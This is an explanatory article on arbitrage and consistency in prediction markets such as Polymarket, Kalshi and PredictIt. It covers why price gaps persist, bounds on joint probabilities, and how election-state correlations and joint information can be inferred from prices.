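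Gebele's team left out the Yes and No contracts on a single outcome because Polymarket keeps both in one order book. A bid of $0.40 for Yes automatically appears as an offer to sell No at $0.60, so the two sides can't disagree at any one moment. The team compared the two sides over a week in May 2026, using 308 million messages from the exchange, and they matched exactly except for 20 isolated errors in the data feed. Cheng and colleagues had counted seven gaps between Yes and No prices in their basketball data, with a median length of 3.6 seconds, and these may have been similar errors.

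Old prices can also create gaps that nobody could have traded on. To count opportunities, though not to measure profits, Saguillo's team used the prices of past trades and carried the last one forward for up to two and a half hours. Suppose Yes last sold at $0.30, and news then raised the chance to 70%. The next buyer of No might pay $0.30, so the recorded prices would add up to $0.60, but nobody would still be selling Yes at $0.30. By this method, 7,051 of 17,218 outcomes showed a gap of at least five cents at some point. Cheng's and Gebele's teams avoided this problem by using live quotes.

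### Older exchanges

Displayed quotes can also understate what a trader could have earned. In *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* (2014), David Rothschild and David Pennock reported a randomized field trial in which they placed several thousand dollars of orders on exchanges that listed identical contracts. More buyers and sellers were willing to trade than the order books showed, and the arbitrage was larger than the displayed quotes suggested. The basketball result rests on displayed quotes, so it may understate the arbitrage for the same reason.

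PredictIt, a US political market that opened in 2014, shows how an exchange's rules can keep price gaps between linked contracts from closing. For most of its history, it let each trader put at most $850 into a contract, kept 10% of the profit on every winning contract, and charged 5% on withdrawals. These rules make it a natural case for studying what stops arbitrage, and Zitzewitz returned to it in *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency* (October 2026).

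In the Vance example, PredictIt's fee on profits removes the guaranteed gain, even before the withdrawal fee. If Vance wins, the Republican contract bought at $0.45 makes $0.55, and PredictIt keeps 5.5 cents of that without deducting the loss on the other contract. The trader receives $0.945 for a pair that cost $0.95. If a Democrat wins, the trader breaks even.

Even without fees, the $850 cap would have left traders little reason to arbitrage. At $0.50 each, $850 buys 1,700 contracts, so one person could earn at most $85 from a five-cent gap. If thousands of people have pushed a price out of line, correcting it takes thousands of arbitrageurs.

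### Why gaps survive

Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage, a phrase associated with a 1997 paper by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. Even a mispricing that everybody sees can persist, because correcting it costs money or ties up money that a trader needs elsewhere.

Thin order books were the main obstacle to arbitrage in the basketball data. Moneyline markets drew an average of $1.4 million in trades per game, while markets on one player's points or rebounds averaged $253. A trader who needs contracts in both kinds of market can only trade as much as the smaller one allows. If only one of the two orders goes through before somebody else takes the other quote, the trader is left with an ordinary bet. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Kwok Ping Tsang and Zichao Yang on Polymarket's 2024 presidential markets, where gaps persisted until the order books could support larger trades.

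The return from a price gap depends on how long the contracts take to pay out, as well as on the size of the gap. A set of contracts that costs $0.98 and pays $1 next week returns about 2% in that week. The Vance trade costs $0.95 and pays at least $1, but only after the November 2028 election. For someone who buys in late 2026, the guaranteed return is about 2.6% a year, so anyone who can earn 4% on a safe deposit would do better to skip the trade.

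Exchanges can shorten the wait for a payout. Kalshi returns some of a trader's money early when a set of positions is certain to pay at least that much, though it may then restrict the sale of those positions. Gebele and colleagues built a working prototype of the swap that Polymarket lacks, which would turn cheap Yes contracts into No contracts or cash before the result. Polymarket sometimes lists placeholder outcomes that can't win, so a No contract on one of them is certain to pay out. The exchange would have to fix the list of real outcomes before allowing swaps, or it would give money away.

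Across exchanges, a trader also faces the risk that two contracts on the same event can settle differently. Polymarket uses UMA, in which someone proposes the result and, if another person disputes it, holders of UMA's digital token vote. At Kalshi, the exchange's own review committee decides. Suppose a trader buys Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi for a total of $0.97. If Polymarket rules that the event didn't happen and Kalshi rules that it did, both contracts pay nothing. A 3% chance of that would cancel the expected profit.

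*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* reports an average gap of 2% to 4% between matching contracts on different platforms. Gaps of that size can therefore occur even when traders on both platforms agree about the event.

Saguillo and colleagues describe a dispute over a Polymarket contract on the 2024 world blitz chess championship, where officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners but the market's rules allowed only one. Traders can't easily avoid such disputes. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) reports earlier work in which language models could reproduce UMA's rulings on existing disputes but couldn't predict which markets people would dispute. The paper's own analysis of contract text also suggests that disputes are hard to predict.

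Finally, someone has to notice that the contracts are linked. The 255,000 contracts that Shi and colleagues covered form more than 32 billion pairs, far too many for people to read. Sorting contracts by topic and date leaves fewer pairs to check, but misses links between contracts that settle on different days. Similar wording is also a poor guide. *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets* (2025), which uses AI agents to look for relations between separately listed contracts, notes that two questions about the same person may involve different places, deadlines, thresholds or sources for the result.

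In an early attempt, Saguillo's team used a 32-billion-parameter model released in early 2025. On the easier task of listing the possible results of a single market, it gave fully correct answers for 101 of 128 markets. Only 13 of the 374 pairs that passed the automatic check were correct. A trader who relied on the other 361 would have believed the profit was certain while betting on election results. Better models should make this search easier, which would do the most to close price gaps that persist because few people have found them.

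### Reading a gap as a forecast

A contradiction proves that at least one price is wrong as a probability, but doesn't identify which one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an example from a language model that answers each question separately. The model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

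Whatever the true probabilities are, the errors in the two forecasts add up to at least ten points. If the 40% is right, for example, the 50% is at least ten points too high. Moving both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the 40% was accurate, this makes a good forecast worse to improve a bad one. The paper describes this as "stealing" strength between forecasts instead of sharing it. Arbitrage between two equally liquid markets does much the same thing.

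How much a gap between prices reveals also depends on what it would cost to close. If anyone could immediately collect a sure profit of five cents by paying one cent in costs, traders have probably not noticed the gap, and the prices are less trustworthy. If the costs are as large as the gap, the prices may stay apart even though every trader knows the right probability, and they then give only a range a few cents wide. A few cents matter little for an event near 50%, but for one priced at two cents they can be the difference between a 1% chance and a 4% chance.

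Waiting for settlement pushes the price of a near-certain event below its probability. Someone who is certain that an event will happen in two years, and who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, should pay no more than about $0.92 for a Yes contract that pays $1. At that price, the matching No contract sells for about $0.08, even though the Yes buyer thinks it has no chance of paying out. The two prices add up to $1, so there is no arbitrage, but neither is a good estimate of its outcome's probability.

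Prices on Kalshi can be biased without contradicting each other. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) used trades in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were informative and became more accurate as markets approached closing. However, cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones won often enough to earn a small profit. If a Yes contract costs five cents but wins only 3% of the time, it is overpriced, yet there is no arbitrage if the No contract costs 95 cents, because the two prices add up to a dollar. Only a trader willing to bet against the unlikely event, and to lose when it happens, can move the price.

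## What do consistent single-event prices leave open about joint outcomes?

Suppose traders have closed every gap between linked markets, and every price on a single event equals its true probability. If the party has a 50% chance of winning state A and a 50% chance of winning state B, its chance of winning both could still be anything from 0 to 50%. In the earlier example, the prices of the four joint contracts imply a 42% chance of winning both, but without those contracts, the two single-state prices would be equally consistent with a 10% chance.

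### The range that two prices allow

The limits come from the fact that no joint outcome can have a negative probability. Let a be the chance of winning A, b the chance of winning B, and x the chance of winning both. The other three joint probabilities follow:

- only A: a − x;
- only B: b − x;
- neither: 1 − a − b + x.

The first two can't be negative, so x can't be larger than a or b. The last can't be negative either, so x must be at least a + b − 1. Therefore

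max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, although George Boole's work in the nineteenth century already implied them. Any value between them is possible, because it leaves all four joint probabilities at zero or above. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives a version that also covers quantities with many possible values, such as share prices. At the upper limit the two quantities rise and fall together, and at the lower limit one is high when the other is low.

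| Price of A | Price of B | Lowest P(A and B) | If independent | Highest P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the prices of $0.70 and $0.60 are compatible with joint probabilities of both 0.30 and 0.60. If the joint probability is 0.30, the party never loses both states, so if it lost A, it would be certain to win B. If the joint probability is 0.60, the party never wins B without A, so if it lost A, it would be certain to lose B.

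A joint price outside the bounds creates an arbitrage. If "both" costs $0.25 in the second row, a trader can buy it along with No on A for $0.30 and No on B for $0.40. The three contracts cost $0.95 and pay at least $1. *ParlayMarket* (2026) lists Kalshi quotes that broke the upper bound, with pairs of events priced higher than the less likely event alone. Inside the bounds there is no arbitrage, so traders looking for a sure profit can't narrow the range further.

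With more events, a computer can find the range by the same reasoning. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) treats every joint probability as an unknown and requires the unknowns to be non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce the marginals. The bounds are the lowest and highest values these rules allow. They are often too wide to be useful, and *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) notes that for options on several assets they may be no tighter than the trivial no-arbitrage limits.

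A contract on both events gives their joint probability directly. *A Copula Function Approach to Infer Correlation in Prediction Markets* (Capponi and Cherubini, 2009) describes three markets that Wolfers and Zitzewitz ran before the 2004 US presidential election. They covered George W. Bush's re-election, Osama bin Laden's capture before the vote, and both events together. The prices implied that Bush had a 67% chance of winning overall and a 91% chance if bin Laden was captured first. Without the third market, the other two prices would have been consistent with any chance of a Bush win given a capture, from 0 to 100%, as long as the capture contract cost less than $0.33.

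### Counting the missing numbers

With n events there are 2ⁿ joint outcomes. Their probabilities add up to 1, so 2ⁿ − 1 of them determine the last. Markets on the single events give n equations for these 2ⁿ − 1 unknowns. For seven swing states, that is 7 equations for 127 unknowns.

Some forecasts need only the seven single-state prices. The average number of states that a party wins is the sum of its prices, whether the states vote alike or independently. The chance that it wins at least four also depends on which states tend to vote together.

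Adding a market for every pair of states would supply 21 more numbers, for a total of 28, and leave 99 unknown. A US presidential election is 56 contests, counting the District of Columbia and the congressional districts in Maine and Nebraska that award their own electoral votes. Specifying their joint distribution takes about 72 quadrillion numbers.

### Why pair prices are not enough

The smallest example needs three states, A, B and C. Suppose a contract on winning any one state costs $0.50 and a contract on winning any two costs $0.25, as they would if the party's results were three tosses of a fair coin. Let t be the chance of winning all three. The chance of winning only A and B is then 0.25 − t, and the same goes for the other two pairs. The chance of winning only A is 0.50 − 0.25 − 0.25 + t, which equals t, and the chance of losing all three is 0.25 − t. Any t from 0 to 0.25 is therefore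 consistent with the prices.

| Outcome | t = 0 | t = 1/8 | t = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins all three | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Wins exactly two | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Wins exactly one | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Wins none | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| **Wins a majority of the three** | **3/4** | **1/2** | **1/4** |

All six prices are the same in the three columns, yet the party's chance of winning at least two states is 75%, 50% or 25%. When t is 1/4, the party wins C exactly when A and B go the same way. The results in A and B together then determine the result in C, although A's result alone doesn't change the probability that the party wins C.

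Pair prices reveal much more when the states are closely related. Suppose each state still costs $0.50 but each pair costs $0.42, as in the two-state example. The chance of winning only A is now t − 0.34, so t must be at least 0.34, and it can't exceed the pair price of 0.42. The chance of winning a majority must therefore lie between 42% and 58%. That range is about a third as wide as before, but either party could still be the favorite.

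### Filling the gap by assumption

Forecasters need a single number, so they use a rule to pick one joint distribution from those the prices allow. The simplest rule is to treat the events as independent and multiply their prices.

Maximum entropy is a more general rule. Among the distributions that match the known prices, it picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability over the outcomes. If only single-event prices are known, it gives the same answer as independence. In the three-state example, it picks t = 1/8 when pairs cost $0.25 and t = 0.38 when they cost $0.42.

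The argument for maximum entropy is that any other choice builds in a pattern that the prices don't support. But a pattern can exist even if no price reflects it. Given only single-state prices, maximum entropy treats Michigan and Wisconsin as unrelated, which nobody who follows US elections believes. Both rules let a forecaster proceed without evidence about how the events are related, so we can't learn about that relationship from a forecast made with either one.

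Experts who build correlations into their forecasts also disagree about them. In 2020, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist* modeled the US presidential election from similar inputs. Adam Pearce's comparison of the two models, described in FlowingData's *comparing correlation in the fivethirtyeight and economist election forecasts* (2020), showed that Hawaii's correlation with Washington and Oregon was about 0.7 in FiveThirtyEight's model and 0.2 in *The Economist*'s.

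Even a table of correlations barely reflects the rare outcomes that can matter, because correlations come mostly from ordinary results. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) considers what a forecaster should conclude if Donald Trump won New Jersey. The win would have little bearing on the rest of the country if the errors in different states were independent, but it would point to a landslide if they shared a national swing. FiveThirtyEight had published 40,000 simulated elections with margins for all 50 states, so readers could look at such rare results directly.

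### Joint probabilities from price movements

The history of single-event prices tells us more about joint outcomes than the prices on any one day. If news that raises the party's price in A usually raises its price in B as well, traders evidently think the two states are related. Under certain conditions, the joint probability can be calculated exactly from how the prices move together.

Let A equal 1 if the party wins state A and 0 if it loses, and define B the same way for state B. Let p₀ and q₀ be today's prices for wins in A and B. The covariance of the two outcomes is P(A and B) − p₀q₀, the joint probability minus what it would be if the outcomes were independent. In the two-state example, it is 0.42 − 0.25 = 0.17.

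1. Each price ends at 0 or 1 when the result arrives. The changes in A's price therefore add up to A − p₀, and the changes in B's price add up to B − q₀.
2. The covariance is the average value of (A − p₀) × (B − q₀). It is therefore the average of one sum of changes multiplied by the other.
3. Multiplying out the sums gives products of changes on the same day and products of changes on different days.
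4. Suppose both prices are unbiased forecasts based on the same information. Then nothing that traders knew on Monday, including Monday's change in A's price, helps to predict Tuesday's change in B's price. Products of changes on different days average zero.
5. Only the same-day products remain:

P(A and B) = p₀q₀ + E[Σ Δpₜ Δqₜ].

Here Δpₜ and Δqₜ are the two price changes on day t, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. To check the formula, suppose state A reports first. If the party wins there, A's price rises by 0.50 and B's price rises by 0.34, from 0.50 to 0.84. If it loses, both prices fall by the same amounts. The product is 0.17 either way. When B reports, A's price no longer moves, so the total stays at 0.17, as it should.

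Real markets may not meet these conditions. If traders in B's market react to news a day late, the two price changes fall on different days, and the same-day products don't capture their relationship. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. The signs of inefficiency they found included negative autocorrelation in daily price changes, meaning that a fall was more likely the day after a rise. Unbiased forecasts would not show this pattern.

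Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested the single-event version of the formula. If A and B are the same event, the formula implies that squared price changes equal, on average, the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is measured as p(1 − p). They used Betfair prices from more than 20,000 games in five sports. Early in games, when each score revealed little about the winner, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Later, when each score revealed more, prices generally moved too little.

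The same errors would distort an estimate of the joint probability. If two prices both rise three points on weak news and both fall back the next day, the formula adds 0.0018 to their covariance, although traders have learned nothing lasting about either event.

The formula also averages over every way events could unfold, while a campaign happens only once. Most of the uncertainty about an election disappears in one night, after the last chance to trade on a forecast. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) separates two sources of covariance between prices, their ordinary drift together and their shared jumps when news arrives. Anyone estimating the joint probability in October has to assume that the jumps on election night will be related in the same way as the smaller movements before it.

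### Estimates from earlier markets

*Modeling a Presidential Prediction Market* found that the prices of state contracts on the exchange Intrade depended on one another during the 2004 campaign. Archak and Ipeirotis (2010), in *Modeling Dependency in Prediction Markets*, later estimated joint probabilities from Intrade's 51 contracts on the Democrats winning each state and Washington, D.C., in 2008.

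Archak and Ipeirotis used price changes because price levels can produce false relationships. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold demonstrated this problem by generating pairs of unrelated series that wandered at random. A standard test found a relationship in about three quarters of the pairs, when it should have found one in only 5%. Archak and Ipeirotis linked the price changes with a copula, a formula that combines separate distributions into a joint one. The choice of copula is an assumption, and they accept that prices alone support no conclusion until the modeler imposes some structure.

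Each state votes only once, so they couldn't check the joint probabilities against results. Instead, they gave the model one state's later prices and had it predict another state's price 15 days ahead. Its mean squared error was 0.119, about 20% lower than the 0.148 from assuming the price wouldn't change. This is good evidence that prices in related states contain information about each other. It is weaker evidence for particular joint probabilities, such as the estimate that a Democratic win in South Dakota would raise the party's chance in North Dakota from 29% to 58%.

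Capponi and Cherubini tried a similar approach on a Tradesports contract that paid if Saddam Hussein lost power by the end of June 2003. On a scale where 1 means that two series rank days in the same order, the contract's price scored 0.81 with a journalist's estimate of the chance of war but only 0.25 with the oil price, even though the journalist's estimate scored 0.65 with oil. Capponi and Cherubini suggest that the contract's traders either overlooked political factors or made the price noisy by gambling. Because they compared levels rather than changes, the problem that Granger and Newbold identified also affects their figures.

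### Ten states in 2024

*The Comovement of Voter Preferences* (Chernov, Elenev and Song) used Polymarket prices and polling averages from ten competitive states between June 1 and October 25, 2024, to estimate the real margin between the parties in each state on each day. A poll can move because voters change their minds or because its own error changes, and prices helped to separate the two. But prices alone were hard to compare across states, because a contract near $0 or $1 barely moves even when many voters switch sides.

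Two common factors explained most of the variation in the estimated margins. The first, a trend toward the Democrats, explained 72.7%. The second, which the researchers interpret as the popularity of the Democratic candidate, explained 20.9%. It fell until mid-July, rose sharply around the time Joe Biden left the race, and fell again from mid-August. No other factor explained more than 2%.

They then simulated 10,000 elections by letting the two factors wander for the 11 days that remained. The simulations gave these chances for Kamala Harris:

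| State | Overall | If she wins Pennsylvania | If she wins North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 12.2% | – | 52.1% |
| North Carolina | 11.2% | 47.9% | – |
| Wisconsin | 24.0% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Michigan | 39.9% | 100% | 86.4% |

Harris was about equally likely to win Pennsylvania or North Carolina, but a win in Pennsylvania was more strongly correlated with wins in Wisconsin and Michigan. With the same ten state probabilities, Trump's chance of winning nationally was 96.8% without correlations between states and 84.2% with them. Harris averaged 240.2 electoral votes in both versions, but the correlations raised the standard deviation from 13.4 to 26.4, which made an upset much more likely.

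These results rest on several assumptions beyond the prices and polls:

- Traders demand the same constant compensation for risk in every state.
- Errors in prices are unrelated to errors in polls and don't carry over from one day to the next.
- Daily shocks follow a normal distribution and are related in the final days as they were earlier.
- Only the two common factors can move between the forecast and the election.

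The last assumption explains the two entries of 100%, because in the simulations Harris cannot suffer a setback in Wisconsin alone. The researchers treat this case and the case with no correlation as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them. The simulations also use the median across 20,000 sets of estimated parameters, which removes much of the uncertainty about where voters stood on October 25.

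An earlier version of *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, dated October 28, 2024, put Trump's chance at 72.6% with correlations and 90% without. The revision moved the main forecast by nearly 12 points, almost as much as removing the correlations did. Trump won, and the final model had put a higher probability on that than the market had. But the election produced only one of the 1,024 possible joint outcomes across ten states, which is far too little to test the whole distribution.

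### Consistent prices without information

If traders don't connect two events, the events' prices won't move together, and even a perfect analysis of price changes will find no relationship. The prices can still be consistent. Suppose a market maker opens a market on seven swing states by pricing each of the 128 joint outcomes at 1/128 of a dollar. A contract on one state then costs $0.50, a contract on a pair of states costs $0.25, and no arbitrage exists. But nobody has traded yet, so the prices contain no information about the election.

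Consistency is necessary but not sufficient for prices to be correct. For example, one market could put the party's chance of winning both A and B at 42% and another could put it at 10%. The prices within each market could be consistent, but at most one of the two estimates would be right.

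## How can someone know about joint outcomes without knowing about the single events?

If one market puts the chance of winning both states at 42% and another puts it at 10%, a trader may be able to tell which is closer without knowing who will win either state. Suppose the trader believes that each state is 50-50, but that there is an 84% chance that states A and B go the same way because their voters are alike. These beliefs give the joint probabilities from the two-state example: 0.42 for both, 0.08 for only A, 0.08 for only B and 0.42 for neither. Both marginals are 0.50, the same as for somebody who knows nothing about either state, so everything this trader knows is joint information.

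### Why contracts on A and B can't express it

Suppose the trader holds u contracts on A, v contracts on B and c dollars in cash, with negative numbers for contracts sold. The table compares this portfolio's payoff with the payoffs of two joint contracts. The "same result" contract pays $1 if the party wins both states or loses both.

| Result | Cash, A and B | "Both" | "Same result" |
|---|---|---|---|
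| Wins both | c + u + v | 1 | 1 |
| Wins only A | c + u | 0 | 0 |
| Wins only B | c + v | 0 | 0 |
| Wins neither | c | 0 | 1 |

The portfolio's payoffs in the top and bottom rows add up to 2c + u + v, and so do its payoffs in the two middle rows, for every choice of u, v and c. For "both", the top and bottom rows add up to 1 and the middle rows add up to 0, so no portfolio can reproduce it. The same check rules out "same result". Adding No contracts doesn't help, because a No on A pays the same as a dollar in cash minus a contract on A.

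The trader can't expect to profit from a rough imitation either. By the trader's own estimate, any portfolio pays c + 0.5u + 0.5v on average, which doesn't depend on the 84%. If both contracts cost $0.50, every portfolio breaks even on average, so the trader has no reason to trade.

The 84% does matter for risk. Someone who owns a contract on A can insure it by buying a No on B, since the pair pays exactly $1 whenever the states go the same way. But this purchase pushes B's price down, and onlookers may wrongly infer that the buyer has bad news about the party in B.

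Adding a contract on "both" solves the problem. Suppose it trades at $0.25, as it would if everyone else thought the states were independent. The trader buys two of them for $0.50 and sells one contract on A and one on B for $1.00, which leaves $0.50. The trader owes $1 if the states split and nothing otherwise. The trader has an 84% chance of keeping the $0.50, so the average gain is $0.34.

### Measuring joint information

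A log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. A forecast of 0.25 for each joint outcome always scores ln 0.25 = −1.386. The trader's forecast scores ln 0.42 = −0.868 if the states go the same way and ln 0.08 = −2.526 if they split. If the chance that they go the same way is in fact 84%, the trader's average score is −1.133, which is about 0.253 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) better than the 0.25 forecast.

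Any gain of this kind splits into a part from the single events and a part from the relationship between them. Start from a forecast that multiplies two marginal prices, and let a and b be the better-informed forecaster's marginal probabilities for the result in each state. For every joint outcome, the ratio of the new probability p to the old one equals three ratios multiplied together:

- a divided by the old marginal for A;
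- b divided by the old marginal for B;
- p divided by a × b.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the average gain is

gain on A alone + gain on B alone + Σ p ln(p ÷ (a × b)).

The last term is the mutual information of the two events. It is zero when they are independent. For two even-odds events, it can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693, which it reaches when one result determines the other. In the trader's case, the gains on A and B are zero, so all 0.253 is mutual information. A trader who made the same correction to an LMSR market maker's prices would expect to earn 0.253b, where b is the market maker's liquidity parameter.

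Most real knowledge is partly about the single events and partly about the dependence between them. Suppose a forecaster gives the party a 60% chance in each state and a 50% chance of winning both, while the market prices a win in each state at $0.50. The total gain is 0.218 nats, of which 0.040 comes from the marginals and 0.178 from the dependence.

Joint prices should be judged on the information they add to what was already available. The added-information test therefore compares their scores with those of the best joint forecast that someone could build from marginal prices at the same moment, using past elections, demographics and the way prices have moved together. Multiplying the marginal prices usually gives too weak a benchmark.

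Suppose past elections suggest that A and B go the same way 80% of the time. Combined with marginal prices of $0.50, this gives joint probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, and an average score of −1.138. The joint prices score −1.133, which is only 0.005 nats better, or about a fiftieth of their lead over independence.

A lead this small is very hard to detect. A researcher would need about 23 unrelated pairs of events like this one for the expected lead over the independent forecast to be twice its standard error, and about 1,400 pairs for the lead over the forecast from past elections.

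Assumed correlations can also hurt a forecast. *Hindsight is 2018*, a review by the small election-forecasting project Polistat, found that the project's forecasts were slightly worse with demographic correlations between states than without them.

### Common causes, constraints and conditions

A common cause can link two events even if nobody can predict the cause. For example, when polls overestimate a candidate, they usually do so in most states at once, but nobody knows beforehand which candidate they will overestimate.

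Six days before the election, FiveThirtyEight's *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away from a blowout* (2024) reported a model that gave Donald Trump a 52% chance of winning and Kamala Harris 48%. The model allowed for a typical polling miss of about 3.8 points on the margin, which favored Trump in half of the simulations and Harris in the other half. A repeat of the four-point miss of 2020 would have given Trump all seven swing states and 312 electoral votes, and the opposite miss would have given Harris all seven and 319. The model therefore gave a 60% chance that one of them would win more than 300 electoral votes, although the race was almost even.

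Nate Silver, who had left FiveThirtyEight, the site he founded, published similar figures from a separate model. During the campaign, The New York Sun's *Vice President Harris Poised for Swing State Sweep* reported that Harris winning all seven swing states was the most common result in Silver's simulations, with about a 40% chance of a sweep by either side. In the final run, according to Silver's *The model exactly predicted the most likely election map* (2024), a Trump sweep was the most common result at 20%, followed by a Harris sweep at 14%. The likelier winner of a sweep had changed, but the chance of a sweep by either side had fallen only from about 40% to 34%. If the seven states had been independent coin tosses, that chance would have been 1.6%.

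Logical and physical constraints can tell a trader even more. Suppose a company has money for one new factory and is choosing between Ohio and Texas. Someone who has seen the budget knows that a contract that pays only if both factories are built is worthless, but may have no idea which state the board prefers. Similarly, a trader can know that one hurricane can't hit two distant cities on the same day without knowing which city, if either, it will hit.

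Someone can know what would follow from a decision without being able to predict the decision. In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson splits a dollar into four contracts, one for each combination of whether the US moves troops and whether war follows. A military analyst may know how much a deployment would change the risk of war without knowing whether the president will order one. *ParlayMarket* separates "factual" knowledge, such as whether oil will pass $100, from "counterfactual" knowledge, such as how the price of bananas will change if oil does.

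### Electability

Election strategists often know more about how a candidate would do in a general election than about who will win the nomination. To calculate the market's estimate of a candidate's chance of winning if nominated, Lott and Stossel (2024), in *Electability*, divide the candidate's probability of winning the general election by the probability of winning the nomination. By this estimate, a candidate at 6% for the presidency and 10% for the nomination has a 60% chance of winning if nominated.

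A strategist who thinks the right figure is 70% can bet on it with two ordinary contracts, which the trader in states A and B couldn't do. A candidate can hardly win the presidency without the nomination, so there are only three outcomes: no nomination, nomination and defeat, and victory. Cash and two contracts can produce any payoff across three outcomes. States A and B have four possible outcomes, so the trader would need a third contract to do the same.

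The strategist buys one "wins the presidency" contract for $0.06 and sells 0.6 of a "wins the nomination" contract for the same amount. If the party picks somebody else, neither contract pays. If it picks this candidate, the strategist gains $0.40 on a victory and loses $0.60 on a defeat. With a 70% chance of victory, the average gain after a nomination is $0.10. The nomination has only a 10% chance, so the overall expected gain is $0.01.

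Small price errors in cheap contracts also distort the estimate badly. If a contract on a candidate winning the presidency costs $0.01, a rise in the price of the nomination contract from $0.02 to $0.03 cuts the candidate's implied electability from 50% to 33%. Lott and Stossel leave out candidates with nomination odds below 4% because trading noise causes such swings.

A candidate's electability depends partly on the opponent. Hassett and Hartley (2016), in *Statistically measuring 2016 presidential candidate electability*, found that Hillary Clinton had the highest electability score among the Democrats. They took this to mean that traders saw a significant probability that the Republicans would nominate someone with little chance in the general election. The Republicans nominated Trump, who beat Clinton.

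A trader who knows how two particular nominees would fare against each other needs contracts on that pairing, which the grid of nominees and winning parties in *More Combinatorial Arbitrage Networks* supplies. Forecasters produce this kind of knowledge early. *Long-Range State-Level 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* (2024) describes a model that forecasts the result a year before the election and in 2024 covered every possible matchup for which polls existed. When Joe Biden withdrew in July 2024, forecasts tied to one matchup suffered most.

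### A conditional probability is not a causal effect

A trader can profit from knowing that two events go together without knowing why, but someone using the price to make a decision needs to know the reason. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 blog post by Dynomight, discusses a play-money market that gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Related markets implied 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone might start a wider war, or declaring one might just show that NATO's leaders were willing to take risks and would probably take others, and the contract would pay the same in both cases.

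Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision draws on information not reflected in the prices. Hanson's remedies include letting insiders trade, announcing the time of the decision and sometimes deciding at random, and *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* repeats some of them. Dynomight replies in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that letting the market make the decision distorts the bids. Suppose a market will flip a coin only if a contract on heads closes above $0.50, and will otherwise refund everyone. A trader who thinks the chance of heads is 40% should still bid more than $0.40, because the flip will mostly go ahead when other traders have found that the coin favors heads.

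### Waiting for the first result

The trader may not need a joint contract if state A reports its result before trading on state B ends. The trader can then buy a Yes contract on B if the party wins A, or a No contract on B if it loses. If B still trades at $0.50, either purchase pays $1 exactly when the states go the same way, so the average gain is 34 cents, the same as from the joint bet.

The trader can even start before A's result. If A's price is a, the trader values a contract on B at

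0.84a + 0.16(1 − a),

as long as the news about A affects B only through A's result. When early returns push A up to $0.70, B is worth about $0.64. If it still costs $0.50, it is cheap.

This works only until other traders make the same connection. If B jumps to $0.70 after a win in A, the trader's average gain falls to 14 cents, and at $0.84 it falls to zero. At $0.84, the trader has no information that the price doesn't already reflect.

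Prices on popular events can move quickly. *Movements in the prediction markets, and going beyond a black-box view*, a 2024 post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, quotes the economist Rajiv Sethi on the debate between Harris and Trump. Sethi reports that within an hour of the debate's start, Harris's chance of winning the election had risen four points to 54% on PredictIt and three points to 50% on Polymarket. Forecasting models, which wait for new polls, would take several days to respond.

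On election night, MNI's *US ELECTIONS* reported that prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning at roughly 90%, while Silver's model showed a narrow edge for Harris. With the market odds already that high, anyone who planned to wait for the last swing states before betting on the presidency was too late.

Knowing the correlations is most useful on a night like that. In the simulations by Chernov, Elenev and Song, a Harris win in Pennsylvania raised her chance of becoming president from 15.8% to 100%. With the same state probabilities but no correlations, the win raised her chance only from 3.2% to 19.5%. A win in Virginia, where she was already the strong favorite, hardly changed her chance in either case.

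Even when waiting works, the trader's information reaches the price late. Until A's result is known, no price reflects the 84%, so a campaign that wants to know its chance of winning both states learns nothing from the trader's information. Afterwards, B's price reflects only the result that occurred in A. If the party wins A, nobody finds out what the trader would have paid for B after a loss.

Some events also settle at the same moment, such as two court rulings released together, so there is no first result to wait for. Primary elections suit the strategy better because they are spread over months. In *The 2008 Presidential Primaries through the Lens of Prediction Markets*, Malhotra and Snowberg used contract prices from that season to study whether primary and caucus results changed candidates' chances in the general election.

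### Is purely joint knowledge rare?

It is probably rare to know about joint outcomes without knowing anything about the single events, because people who study two states closely enough to know that they vote alike usually have some idea who will win them. But joint information can still matter when a forecaster also has a view on the single events. In the 60% example above, the forecaster had a view on both states, and about four fifths of the gain still came from the dependence between them. The forecaster could have earned only the other fifth by trading in separate markets on A and B.

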